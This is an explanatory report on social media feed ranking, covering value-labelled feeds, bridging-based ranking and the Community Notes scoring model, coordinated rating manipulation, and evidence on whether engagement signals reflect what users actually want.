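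GPT-4o did slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.165 between its ratings and an individual's. This is compatible with Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that the model came closer to the average rating than a typical person did, because a model can stay close to the average of several people's ratings and still predict one particular person's ratings poorly.

Training the model on posts that people agreed about raised the correlation to 0.29. Epstein and colleagues then asked each person 25 questions about sample posts and adjusted the model's labels to fit that person's answers, which raised the correlation to 0.33. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but there is no single correct answer where people disagree.

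Errors on individual posts matter less across a whole feed. Caring was among the values people disagreed about most, yet they easily recognised feeds ranked by it, perhaps because mistakes on a few of the 20 posts didn't hide the overall pattern. But people whose posts are wrongly demoted still lose readers.

Bias is more serious, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Jia and colleagues warn that a model may mislabel a community's political posts if it misinterprets how that community speaks. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that language models tend to reflect Western values, and that the lack of agreed labels makes such bias hard to detect. Personal adjustment can help when the values are the user's own. When the values are a society's, everyone needs the same labels, so a platform would have to check its errors separately for different groups.

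Some errors come from the instructions rather than the model. Jia and colleagues' instructions for "support for undemocratic practices" give a post 2 points if it contains name-calling or emotion, even if it doesn't support any undemocratic practice, and 3 points if it supports one and contains both name-calling and emotion. The instructions have no rating for a calm, polite post arguing that a party should ignore an election result. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers no better than chance on this attitude. This hardly affected the totals, because the researchers gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating, but exceptions would appear every day on a platform with millions of posts.

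### Expressing a value and serving it

A post can express a value without advancing it. A company's advertisement may be full of warm language about caring for families but help them less than a dry article on how to claim a benefit. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' model would probably score the advertisement higher on caring, because the model labels only what a post expresses.

Topics are no better as a guide. Stray and colleagues give the example of a post about football, which might just report the score or might invite friends to watch a match together, which could strengthen their friendships. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an engineer at a news organisation recalls a recommender that linked a report of arson attacks at a New York synagogue to an article about Holocaust Memorial Day. The topics were related, but the editors felt the link might be inappropriate.

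Supporters can reply that ranking posts by the values they express is still useful to a user who wants to see more of a value. Someone who asks for posts about humility gets them, whether or not reading them makes that person humbler. This reply doesn't work for a society's values, which are meant to change how people treat each other.

In that case, researchers have to measure the effect on readers, as Jia and colleagues did. Ranking by their score reduced hostility to the other party but had no effect on support for undemocratic practices, although the score included ratings for both. A platform that had looked only at the posts in its feed would have assumed that it had reduced both.

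### Writing for the classifier

Once a feed ranks posts higher for expressing a value, people have a reason to fake that value. Stray and colleagues discuss this problem as *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less trustworthy when important decisions depend on it. For example, a teacher may prepare pupils for a test instead of teaching the subject.

Suppose the person who wrote the angry political post learns how the value-ranked feed works. They add an opening line about protecting families and tone down the language, which raises the benevolence label to 0.7 and lowers the power label to 0.2. The score rises from −0.60 to 0.50, and the post moves from last place to second, even though it still contains the same accusation. Jia and colleagues also warn about posts containing text designed to trick the language model.

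A label based on text alone may be easier to manipulate than a count of replies, because an author fully controls the text that a language model reads, while faking engagement requires other people or accounts to act. Supporters can point out that publishers manipulate engagement too, as Facebook found with comments that contained only a full stop.

Swedish Radio offers some evidence of what happens when people adapt to a stated value. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on research inside the broadcaster between 2018 and 2023, found that reporters began spending less time at their desks and using more sounds that conveyed a place. The study concludes that the system changed journalism more by rewarding certain kinds of work than by sorting stories. Zachrison had welcomed the move away from desks because the broadcaster wanted more reporting on location.

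In this case, the easiest way to get a higher rating was often to do better work. A reporter can't easily fool colleagues about having recorded an interview in a distant village. Other public service values on the list, such as strong emotion, are easier to exaggerate. The broadcaster also employs its reporters and its editors know them, while an open platform has millions of authors whom its staff don't know.

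*Managing Public Service*, a study of the same project, found that the broadcaster also used it to generate data about journalists' work. Journalists whose managers watch their ratings have more reason to chase a high rating, even if it doesn't reflect the quality of the story.

A platform can make manipulation harder by combining text labels with evidence that a post's author doesn't control, such as survey answers from readers. Stray and colleagues also recommend monitoring the gap between a measure and the value it is meant to capture. In practice, this means regularly asking people to judge new posts, including some that the model has scored highly.

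### When values conflict

Values can also conflict. Stray and colleagues give the example of free expression and safety, since letting people say anything can leave others feeling threatened. Respecting a user's choices can conflict with protecting that user. If a platform can tell that someone has an eating disorder, it has to decide whether to show them the dieting videos they ask for.

Setting weights forces a decision about such conflicts, but a simple weighted sum can't express every preference. A user can make caring twice as important as achievement, but can't ask for caring only in political posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that users could express such conditions in ordinary language.

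People can even agree on a value and still want opposite recommendations. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) sets out what diversity in news would require under different theories of democracy. Suppose 80% of a country holds one view and 20% another. Under a participatory theory, the views would get space in proportion to their support, 80 to 20. Under a deliberative theory, where the priority is reasoned debate, they would get equal space. Under a critical theory, where the aim is to challenge the powerful, the minority view would get 80%.

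These theories also disagree about emotion, with the deliberative theory favouring calm articles and the critical theory favouring emotional ones. Working systems differ in the same way. Swedish Radio gives a story credit for conveying strong emotions, while Jia and colleagues' guide counts emotion against a post. A protest song or an account of police violence might do well under the first rule and badly under the second.

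Supporters reply that engagement-based ranking also has to settle these conflicts, but without anyone stating the choice. Publishing the weights would at least let critics see that a feed penalises emotion and argue that it shouldn't. But that would leave open who is right and who gets to choose the values for everyone else.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that people who choose which values their feeds favour will stop seeing any others. They suggest limiting how far a value in a user's feed can move from its usual level in other people's feeds, so that someone could ask for less tradition but not remove it completely. They also suggest including posts that go against a user's values but that people on different sides appreciate, an idea known as bridging.

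## The case for ranking by agreement across divides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. Like an engagement-based feed, it learns from behaviour such as likes and ratings, but it is designed to use these signals to support a value stated in advance, constructive relations between groups.

In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argues for ranking by agreement across divides because ranking affects what people publish. Attention brings money, status and power, so a feed that gives divisive posts more attention rewards the politicians and journalists who produce them. Ovadya thinks neither chronological order nor user choice does enough to change this, and wants feeds to reward people who bridge divides instead. Given two articles about immigration, a bridging feed would favour the one that helps each side understand the other.

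### What counts as bridging

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, define the goal of bridging as "an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides", which allows for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A feed is bridging to the extent that the posts it shows cause such an increase. People can still disagree about abortion or taxes, as long as they argue less destructively.

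A platform can't observe mutual understanding directly, so it needs a proxy. It could survey people about their feelings towards the other side, or train a model to detect contempt in posts. The most common choice is *diverse approval*, meaning approval from people who normally disagree. It requires only votes or reactions, so it works in any language and for videos as well as text. Supporters think readers take a message more seriously when someone unexpected endorses it. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that the evidence for this signal is limited.

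Ranking by agreement across divides is different from simply showing people more posts from the other side. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that showing people more of these posts works, because some research has found that it can make relations worse.

*Max-min agreement* is perhaps the simplest way to rank by diverse approval, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). It scores each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. The table applies this rule to the four posts from the earlier example, using invented approval rates and assuming that 80% of users belong to one political camp and 20% to another.

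| Post | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All users | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: friend's photo | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B: angry political post | 90% | 5% | 73% | 5% |
| C: local newspaper's explainer | 60% | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| D: cat clip | 80% | 75% | 79% | 75% |

Ranking by overall approval puts the angry post second, because the larger camp likes it so much. Max-min agreement puts it last.

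### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-documented use of diverse approval is Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts on X. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021. Volunteers write short notes, and other volunteers rate them "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows a note to everyone if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful.

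The system doesn't ask contributors about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from their ratings, using a model that predicts how each person would rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The **overall mean** captures how readily contributors in general rate notes as helpful.
- The **rater intercept** captures how generous this person is compared with others.
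- The **rater factor** is the person's position on a scale of viewpoints, and the **note factor** shows which end of that scale the note appeals to.
- The **note intercept** captures how helpful people find the note after allowing for everything else.

The software estimates all these numbers by looking for the values that bring its predictions closest to the real ratings, while penalising large values. It minimises the sum of the squared prediction errors, plus 0.15 times the squares of the intercepts, plus 0.03 times the squares of the factors (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*).

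The model penalises intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can. If people at opposite ends of the scale disagree about a note, the note gets a large factor and a small intercept, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains. If both ends like the note, viewpoint can't explain its ratings, and its intercept rises.

### Two notes, two raters

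Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and two raters each have an intercept of 0. One has a factor of +1 and the other a factor of −1. They rate two notes on the same post.

| Note | Intercept | Factor | Predicted rating at +1 | Predicted rating at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed note | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Partisan note | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

For the even-handed note, the first prediction is 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 + (1 × 0.1) = 0.8. Predictions can fall below 0 or above 1 because the model simply adds up its terms.

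X shows a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40, so the even-handed note would appear and the partisan one would not, however highly raters at +1 rated it. If nine out of ten raters were at +1, ranking by average rating would instead favour the partisan note, which would average 1.02 against 0.78 for the even-handed note.

The same model is still at the core of Community Notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the current rules. A note's intercept must still reach 0.40, and its factor must now be between −0.5 and 0.5, so the partisan note would fail both tests. Other checks include a minimum margin of "helpful" over "not helpful" ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour, for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters. It can withdraw a note for two weeks after it is written, and then the note's status becomes permanent. Since November 2025, a second model called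 the Gaussian scorer has also approved some notes with fewer ratings.

X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check its decisions. Before X added the second model, *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7% of X's decisions on a set of notes.

### Why good notes wait

The penalty on intercepts also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that, for a note with k ratings, the intercept is approximately:

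note intercept = average surplus × k ÷ (k + 9)

A rating's surplus is how far it exceeds what the model predicts from the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the match in viewpoint. A note with an average surplus of 0.6 has an intercept of only 0.32 after ten ratings and needs 18 to reach 0.40.

This makes it harder for a few lucky or coordinated ratings to get a note published. But Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that met every requirement of the core model except the intercept. A third of them had ratings that were good enough but too few in number. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no more ratings from established contributors after their first day.

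### Twitter's first results

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared the new method with the rule it replaced, which approved a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". In a survey experiment in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22% less likely to agree. Democrats found the new method's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the notes used for comparison, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

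The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the winning algorithm's result may be partly luck. In a new survey in April 2022, the notes it selected reduced agreement by 26%. Twitter also tested notes on its live service, where people who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. That test compared showing notes with showing none, so it didn't measure how much bridging contributed.

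### Accuracy, speed and reach

Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) review later research in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* and report that contributors and professional fact-checkers often reach the same conclusions. The two aren't fully independent, because one note in twenty cites a fact-checking source. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

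X also shows some notes to contributors at random, which reduces the bias from people choosing what to rate. For notes published between November 2025 and August 2026, Laprevotte found that 91% of these ratings were "helpful", leaving out those that were only "somewhat helpful". This is a good sign of quality, but it measures opinion rather than accuracy.

Slowness is a bigger weakness. Notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, according to research Laprevotte cites. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. Reposts fall by nearly half once a note appears, but most of the audience has already seen the post without it. Public criticism of the delays led X to pilot new scoring in November 2025, according to a comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

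Most notes never appear. X published about 11% of the 857,000 notes in Laprevotte's data. Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for its own platforms in 2025, publishes 6%. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study that found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got a visible one.

Some of these notes don't deserve to appear, such as those arguing that a post needs no note. But Laprevotte's tests suggest that X could publish many more with only a modest loss of quality. His rule approves a note if the evidence from both sides is at least as strong as it was for five notes X had already approved, with a safety margin against hostile ratings. The rule would have added about 36,000 notes to X's 92,000 when applied to past data. When raters were assigned at random, 86% of their ratings of the added notes were "helpful", compared with 91% for all the notes X published.

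Accurate notes don't necessarily improve relations between groups. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that, after a note appears on a post, anger in the replies rises by 13% and moral outrage by 16%. Community Notes is good evidence that approval from people with different views can identify useful information, but it was not designed to test whether bridging makes people less hostile.

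### Facebook's comments

In 2020, an internal Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience were of much higher quality than those with engagement from a like-minded one. Cunningham and colleagues list less engagement with bullying comments and more helpful and respectful language among the signs of quality. Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023) reports that comments with positive reactions from diverse audiences were also "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

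These findings suggest that a platform can use reactions alone to identify comments that are more civil, but they don't show that promoting those comments makes anyone friendlier. Part of the difference may also come from the subject, because a comment about a recipe can please both camps and give nobody a reason to report it.

### Which divide

Community Notes places everyone on a single scale, which reflects whichever division best explains the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one scale to avoid *overfitting*, or mistaking accidental patterns in the data for real ones. X expects to add more scales as it collects more data. When Twitter tried a second scale in 2022, predictions barely improved.

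But a divide can matter greatly to a small group without affecting the average prediction much. Suppose a note repeats a prejudice against a religious minority that makes up 5% of raters. If people at both ends of the main scale share the prejudice, the note gets a high intercept, and the minority's objections lower it only slightly. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that a prejudice can unite left and right, and suggest extra limits on what a bridging system may promote. A platform could require approval from the group a post is about, but it would need to know who belongs to that group.

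Some critics argue that platforms shouldn't try to bridge certain divides, for example when one side doesn't respect human rights. Others say that conflict drives social change. Supporters reply that bridging is meant to improve how people argue, not to stop them arguing. That is the goal, but diverse approval is an imperfect measure of it. A polite campaign for an unpopular minority's rights may win no approval from its opponents, and a bridging feed would then rank it low.

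### Bland posts

Ranking by diverse approval could fill feeds with pleasant but trivial posts, like the cat clip that came first in the max-min example. Ovadya and Thorburn accept this risk and suggest adding other signals that reward more substantial content.

Another solution is to compare only posts on the same subject. The newspaper's explainer would then compete with the angry political post rather than the cat clip, and would win by 50% to 5%. Community Notes largely avoids the problem because each note responds to a particular post.

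### True notes that one side rejects

Suppose an accurate note with an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 0.6 corrects a false claim that is popular with people at −1. With the same overall mean as before, the predicted ratings are 1.1 at +1 and −0.1 at −1, and X doesn't show the note. The model can't distinguish a note that people at −1 rejected because it was wrong from one they rejected because they didn't like what it said.

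X often appears not to show accurate notes. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election. They also cite research showing that accurate notes are less likely to appear on more polarising subjects.

Wojcik and colleagues preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones, which could harm users and Twitter's reputation. This caution makes sense for a label that appears under somebody else's post, but it means readers can't take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true. A platform could also employ professional fact-checkers for claims that still divide contributors.

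### Coordinated raters

People can also organise to get notes removed. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note on a post by the account Shadow of Ezra. The note gained "helpful" status after about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to vote the note down, and the note lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the appeal worked. Researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

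In Laprevotte's tests of X's current system, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts working together could get only 4% of their targets published. The system is therefore much better at keeping bad notes out than at protecting good ones. Laprevotte's own rule cuts suppression to 6% but raises successful promotion to 18%.

Attackers can also pretend to disagree with each other. A group could spend months building rating histories at opposite ends of the scale and then endorse the same note. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X's defences include software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together and a waiting period to gather more ratings before a note appears. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the core model gives all raters equal influence after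 allowing for their viewpoints. They propose also estimating each rater's reliability, which should make manipulation harder and reduce the number of ratings a note needs.

### From notes to whole feeds

Ranking a feed is harder than approving notes on Community Notes. Contributors there answer a specific question about whether a note is helpful, while a like can mean many things. Many posts mainly reach people who already agree with the author, so there may be few reactions from people who disagree. A feed also has to rank a post within minutes, before most reactions arrive.

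A platform could address the shortage of data by predicting how people on each side would react, just as it already predicts likes. It could then add a bridging term to its ranking formula. In the four-post example, adding twice the max-min score, written as a decimal, to each post's engagement score gives 1.80 for the photo, 1.40 for the angry post, 1.16 for the explainer and 1.85 for the cat clip. The angry post drops from first place to third. The explainer overtakes the angry post only if the bridging term's weight exceeds about 2.5, and it never overtakes the cat clip.

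A weight that high could reduce engagement, at least at first. Ovadya argues that a less hostile platform might keep more users in the long run, attract advertisers and spend less on moderation. Meta was paying a single contractor more than $500 million a year for that work. He accepts that these reasons may not persuade managers whose pay depends on short-term results.

Some smaller services already use bridging in their main feeds. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes Sparkable, a non-profit platform that promotes posts rated highly by people who have disagreed on other topics. The report also counts the video service Dailymotion as an example, because Dailymotion's 2023 feed added videos with strong or different opinions on subjects the user already liked. That method is closer to showing people the other side, which Ovadya and Thorburn warn can backfire.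 Researchers have also tested bridging across whole feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge and the 2026 Copenhagen experiment.

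## Whether behaviour shows what people want

A feed that ranks by predicted likes, replies or return visits relies on people's *revealed preferences*, meaning what their behaviour suggests they want. Surveys collect *stated preferences*, meaning what people say they want. If the two largely agree, a platform can improve its feed just by choosing better behavioural signals. If they often conflict, the platform has to ask people what they want or rank by values that someone has stated.

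### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may think the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away. A platform can make this mistake even if it cares only about its users' happiness, and so can a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the user's past activity.

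In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the impulsive self likes an item, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stop. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and only its gains count as value to the user. The model has four main variables:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Value (v) | Average benefit of an item while the reflective self still wants more |
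| Outside option (W) | What the user would gain by spending that time on something else |
| Span (q) | Probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| Moreishness (p) | Probability that an item sends the impulsive self straight on to the next |

A visit has two phases. The reflective self wants an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self may keep scrolling for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs the user W in lost time. This gives:

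session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The user stays away if the value would be negative. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its content increasingly moreish.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 items | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 items | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

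When p is 0.9, the user wants five items but looks at 14. The first five are worth (3 − 1) × 5 = 10, and the other nine reduce that value by 9. If a platform measured only session length, its feed would seem to be improving until the user suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

Sessions could also grow to 14 items because the user stayed interested longer. With no impulsive scrolling and a span of about 0.93, a visit of that length would be worth 28 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length alone.

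Shorter visits can therefore be better for the user. Suppose the platform replaces one item in ten with a break reminder that has no value and no pull. This lowers p from 0.9 to 0.81 and v from 3 to 2.7. If the span stays the same, the average visit falls from 14 items to about 9, but its value rises from 1 to about 4.

Engagement can mislead even when people aren't scrolling impulsively. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have answered their question. If v fell from 3 to 1.5 and q rose to 0.9, with p at 0, sessions would double from five items to ten, but their value would halve from 10 to 5.

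Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If v started at 3 and rose by as much as p, the best feed for the user would have a p of about 0.55 and be worth 11.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Session lengths can't show whether the content in a real feed meets these conditions.

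### What return visits reveal

According to Cunningham, platforms' leaders care most about retention and would accept a substantial loss of daily users now if they were confident of having more later. In this model, retention seems a better measure of value than session length, because the user's reflective self decides whether to come back.

But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. The user in the table keeps returning whether a visit is worth 10 or 1, so retention doesn't fall until visits have lost almost all their value.

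Return visits are more informative across many users, because people have different alternatives. A user with an outside option of 2 would gain 3 from a visit when p is 0.5 but lose 3 when p is 0.8, and so would leave while the first user stayed and scrolled for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at the number of users as well as the length of their sessions.

The model also assumes that people correctly estimate what a visit is worth to them. It leaves out how past use can change later cravings, an effect economists include in models of addictive substances. Return visits may therefore be weaker evidence of value than the model implies.

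In the Meta study described earlier, asking people how likely they were to return helped predict next-day visits, but asking whether a video was worth their time did not. Bakhshi and colleagues also found that people's average answers to the two questions correlated at 0.63, a considerable overlap. If next-day visits were a good measure of what people find worthwhile, asking whether a video was worth their time should have helped too, unless a single video has too little effect on next-day visits to detect.

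People's answers about whether they would return were most useful for predicting visits when those people had little recorded activity. For this group, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a visit by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. A platform may therefore need to ask people directly when it has little data on their behaviour.

### Inferring value from one trusted signal

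Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, use many kinds of behaviour without assuming that each one shows approval. They treat whether a user values a post as a hidden yes-or-no variable and infer it from everything the user does. The method needs an *anchor*, one action whose meaning the designers trust. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button, assuming that people who press it almost never value the post.

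A simplified example shows how an anchor helps to interpret other actions. Suppose people press the button on 2% of the posts they don't value and never on posts they do value. If they press it on 1% of the posts they click, they don't value half of those posts. If they press it on 0.4% of the posts they retweet, they don't value a fifth of those. A retweet is therefore stronger evidence of value than a click, because people value 80% of the posts they retweet and 50% of the posts they click.

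The full method allows the chance of pressing the button to depend on the user's other actions. To estimate this, Milli and colleagues compared posts recommended at random with posts chosen by an algorithm, assuming that people valued more of the second group. They warn that this gives only a rough estimate, because an algorithm trained to get clicks will increase clicks for reasons other than value.

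In a model based on data from millions of Twitter users, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. The model can also learn from combinations of actions. A reply with a like, for example, could count for more than the two actions would separately, which isn't possible in a simple weighted sum.

The designers still decide what "value" means when they choose the anchor. "See less often" might separate angry replies from friendly ones, but it would probably miss compulsive use, because someone who enjoys each clip but regrets the whole evening has no reason to press it on any of them. Milli and colleagues assessed how well the model captured their idea of value, but not whether users were better off with a feed based on it.

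### Which actions match people's values

Newer evidence also suggests that some actions reveal much more than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the study of 715 X users described at the start. The values users said they held correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values X's algorithm amplified when it chose among those posts.

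The researchers also recorded what people did in the 24 hours after joining the study. The table shows how closely the values in the posts they acted on matched their own.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Following, reposting and liking reflected people's stated values to some extent, while replying hardly did. This is a problem for a formula like X's, which gives replies much more weight than likes.

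The low figures for replies fit Epstein's explanation that the algorithm wrongly treats arguments as a sign of interest. But the researchers haven't tested this directly, and the figures rest on little data. Participants took 961 recorded actions, and if 6.8% were replies, as in the engagement data overall, that is only about 65 replies. People may also enjoy arguing, so a reply to a disagreeable post isn't always a sign that they didn't want to see it. These results support changing the weights more than they support abandoning behavioural signals.

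### The Twitter experiment

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they wanted the posts Twitter chose for them. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts in their algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The extension covered the screen while it did this so that they didn't see the feed in advance. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order. Some took part more than once, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

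For each post, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they judged which side it favoured and whether it showed *out-group animosity* (hostility towards the other political side), and said how it made them feel about people on the left and right.

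Angry posts may get more engagement partly because people choose to follow angry accounts. The chronological feed served as a control for this, because those accounts appear there too. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of ranking, because Twitter's algorithm could also add posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

The researchers measured differences in standard deviations (SD), based on how much the chronological feeds varied between participants. Posts in the algorithmic feed expressed more anger (+0.47 SD) and more out-group animosity (+0.24 SD) than posts in the chronological feed. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that 62% of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% expressed out-group animosity, compared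 with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed.

After reading posts the algorithm selected, people felt angrier and worse about the other political side, but also slightly happier. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their feeds for retention.

Overall, people wanted the posts the algorithm chose slightly more than those in the chronological feed (+0.06 SD), but they wanted its political posts less (−0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so behaviour and stated preference conflicted most clearly over politics. For posts in general, the algorithm did at least as well as chronological order, but its advantage was small given its large effect on use.

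Some participants may have disliked the political posts because of their politics rather than their angry tone. The algorithm also showed more posts from the other political side, which made up 16% of political posts in its feed, compared with 11% in the chronological feed.

The main findings didn't depend only on participants' judgements of tone, because GPT-4's ratings of the same posts gave similar results. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions on about 20 posts in a row, which may have tired them. They also gave their reactions immediately, so the experiment didn't measure lasting effects on attitudes.

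### Re-ranking by stated preference

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. They gave each post 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each user's ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they took half a point off any post with out-group animosity. A hostile post that the user wanted still scored 0.5, so it ranked above a non-hostile post that left them indifferent. The penalty therefore only affected the order of posts that had received the same answer.

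The table shows how each feed differed from the chronological one, in SD.

| Measure | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference with tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger that Twitter's algorithm added, but the feed was still slightly angrier than a chronological one. It also showed fewer partisan and hostile posts than Twitter's algorithm, almost entirely because it removed posts from the other political side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up 33% of political posts, compared with 34% in Twitter's feed. Readers' feelings about the other side did not differ significantly between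 the two feeds.

The tie-breaking version halved the share of such attacks to 17%, while giving people just as many posts they wanted. This worked because many posts had the same survey answer, so the feed could choose among them to reduce attacks. In the feed based on stated preference alone, the average score was 0.89 out of 1, so most users had nearly ten posts that they wanted to see.

The simulation had only about 20 posts per user, or around 18 after removing duplicates, so re-ranking could drop only about eight. Twitter's algorithm had also picked roughly half of the pool. A platform with thousands of posts might find polite ones from the other side that people would welcome, and also many more attacks on the other side that people would ask to see, so these results may not carry over to a full feed.

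### How far to trust the answers

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than surveys, because people's answers may not predict what they do and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Some of the Twitter users may not have wanted to admit that they enjoy angry political posts. But embarrassment can't fully explain the users' answers, because they were willing to ask for posts attacking the other side.

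Answers also depend heavily on wording. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that "Does this post make you angry?" often gets significantly different answers from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Researchers use indirect questions like the second one when people might not answer honestly about themselves. This can reduce self-flattering answers, but the platform then learns how someone thinks other people would react instead of what that person wants.

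Another problem is that most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy test to pass, so the answers don't separate somewhat worthwhile videos from very worthwhile ones. YouTube has tried to spread out the answers with a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Companies can also choose a survey question for the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can test different wordings until it finds a harmless-sounding question that justifies demoting posts it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers were related to other measures of misinformation.

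Better questions won't necessarily stop people from favouring their own political side. In a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues contrast this with their own findings on Twitter, where ranking by stated preference showed people more posts from their own political group. People may see favouring their own race as a bias they would like to correct, but favouring their own party as a considered choice. If so, asking them to reflect won't produce a balanced feed, and anyone who wants one has to add balance as a separate aim, as the tie-breaking rule did.

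### What would settle the question

A platform could start by comparing people's satisfaction after short and long visits. In the model, when moreishness exceeds span, visits eventually become worse for the user as they get longer. With p at 0.9 and the other numbers from the earlier example, satisfaction would rise with visit length at first and then fall.

The platform could also ask users how much time they want to spend and compare their answers with how much they do spend. In the same example, the user wants five items and sees 14. The gap of nine equals p/(1 − p), so p is 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply trying to close this gap, because someone who never visits has no regrets but also gains nothing.

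Stronger evidence would come from a long trial that randomly assigned people to feeds based on different signals. One group's feed could rely on likes, reposts and watch time, another's on predicted survey answers, and a third's on value inferred from an anchor. Quality filters and the supply of posts would have to be the same for everyone. After several months, researchers would ask people how much of their time on the platform they regretted and let them choose which feed to keep.

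If the survey group used the platform less but also had fewer regrets and chose to keep its feed, that would be good evidence that behaviour had been misleading. If regret was equally common in both groups and people preferred the behaviour-based feed, better behavioural signals would probably be enough. The final questions should differ from the one used to rank posts, because the survey group's feed was designed to get good answers to that question and would have an advantage on it.

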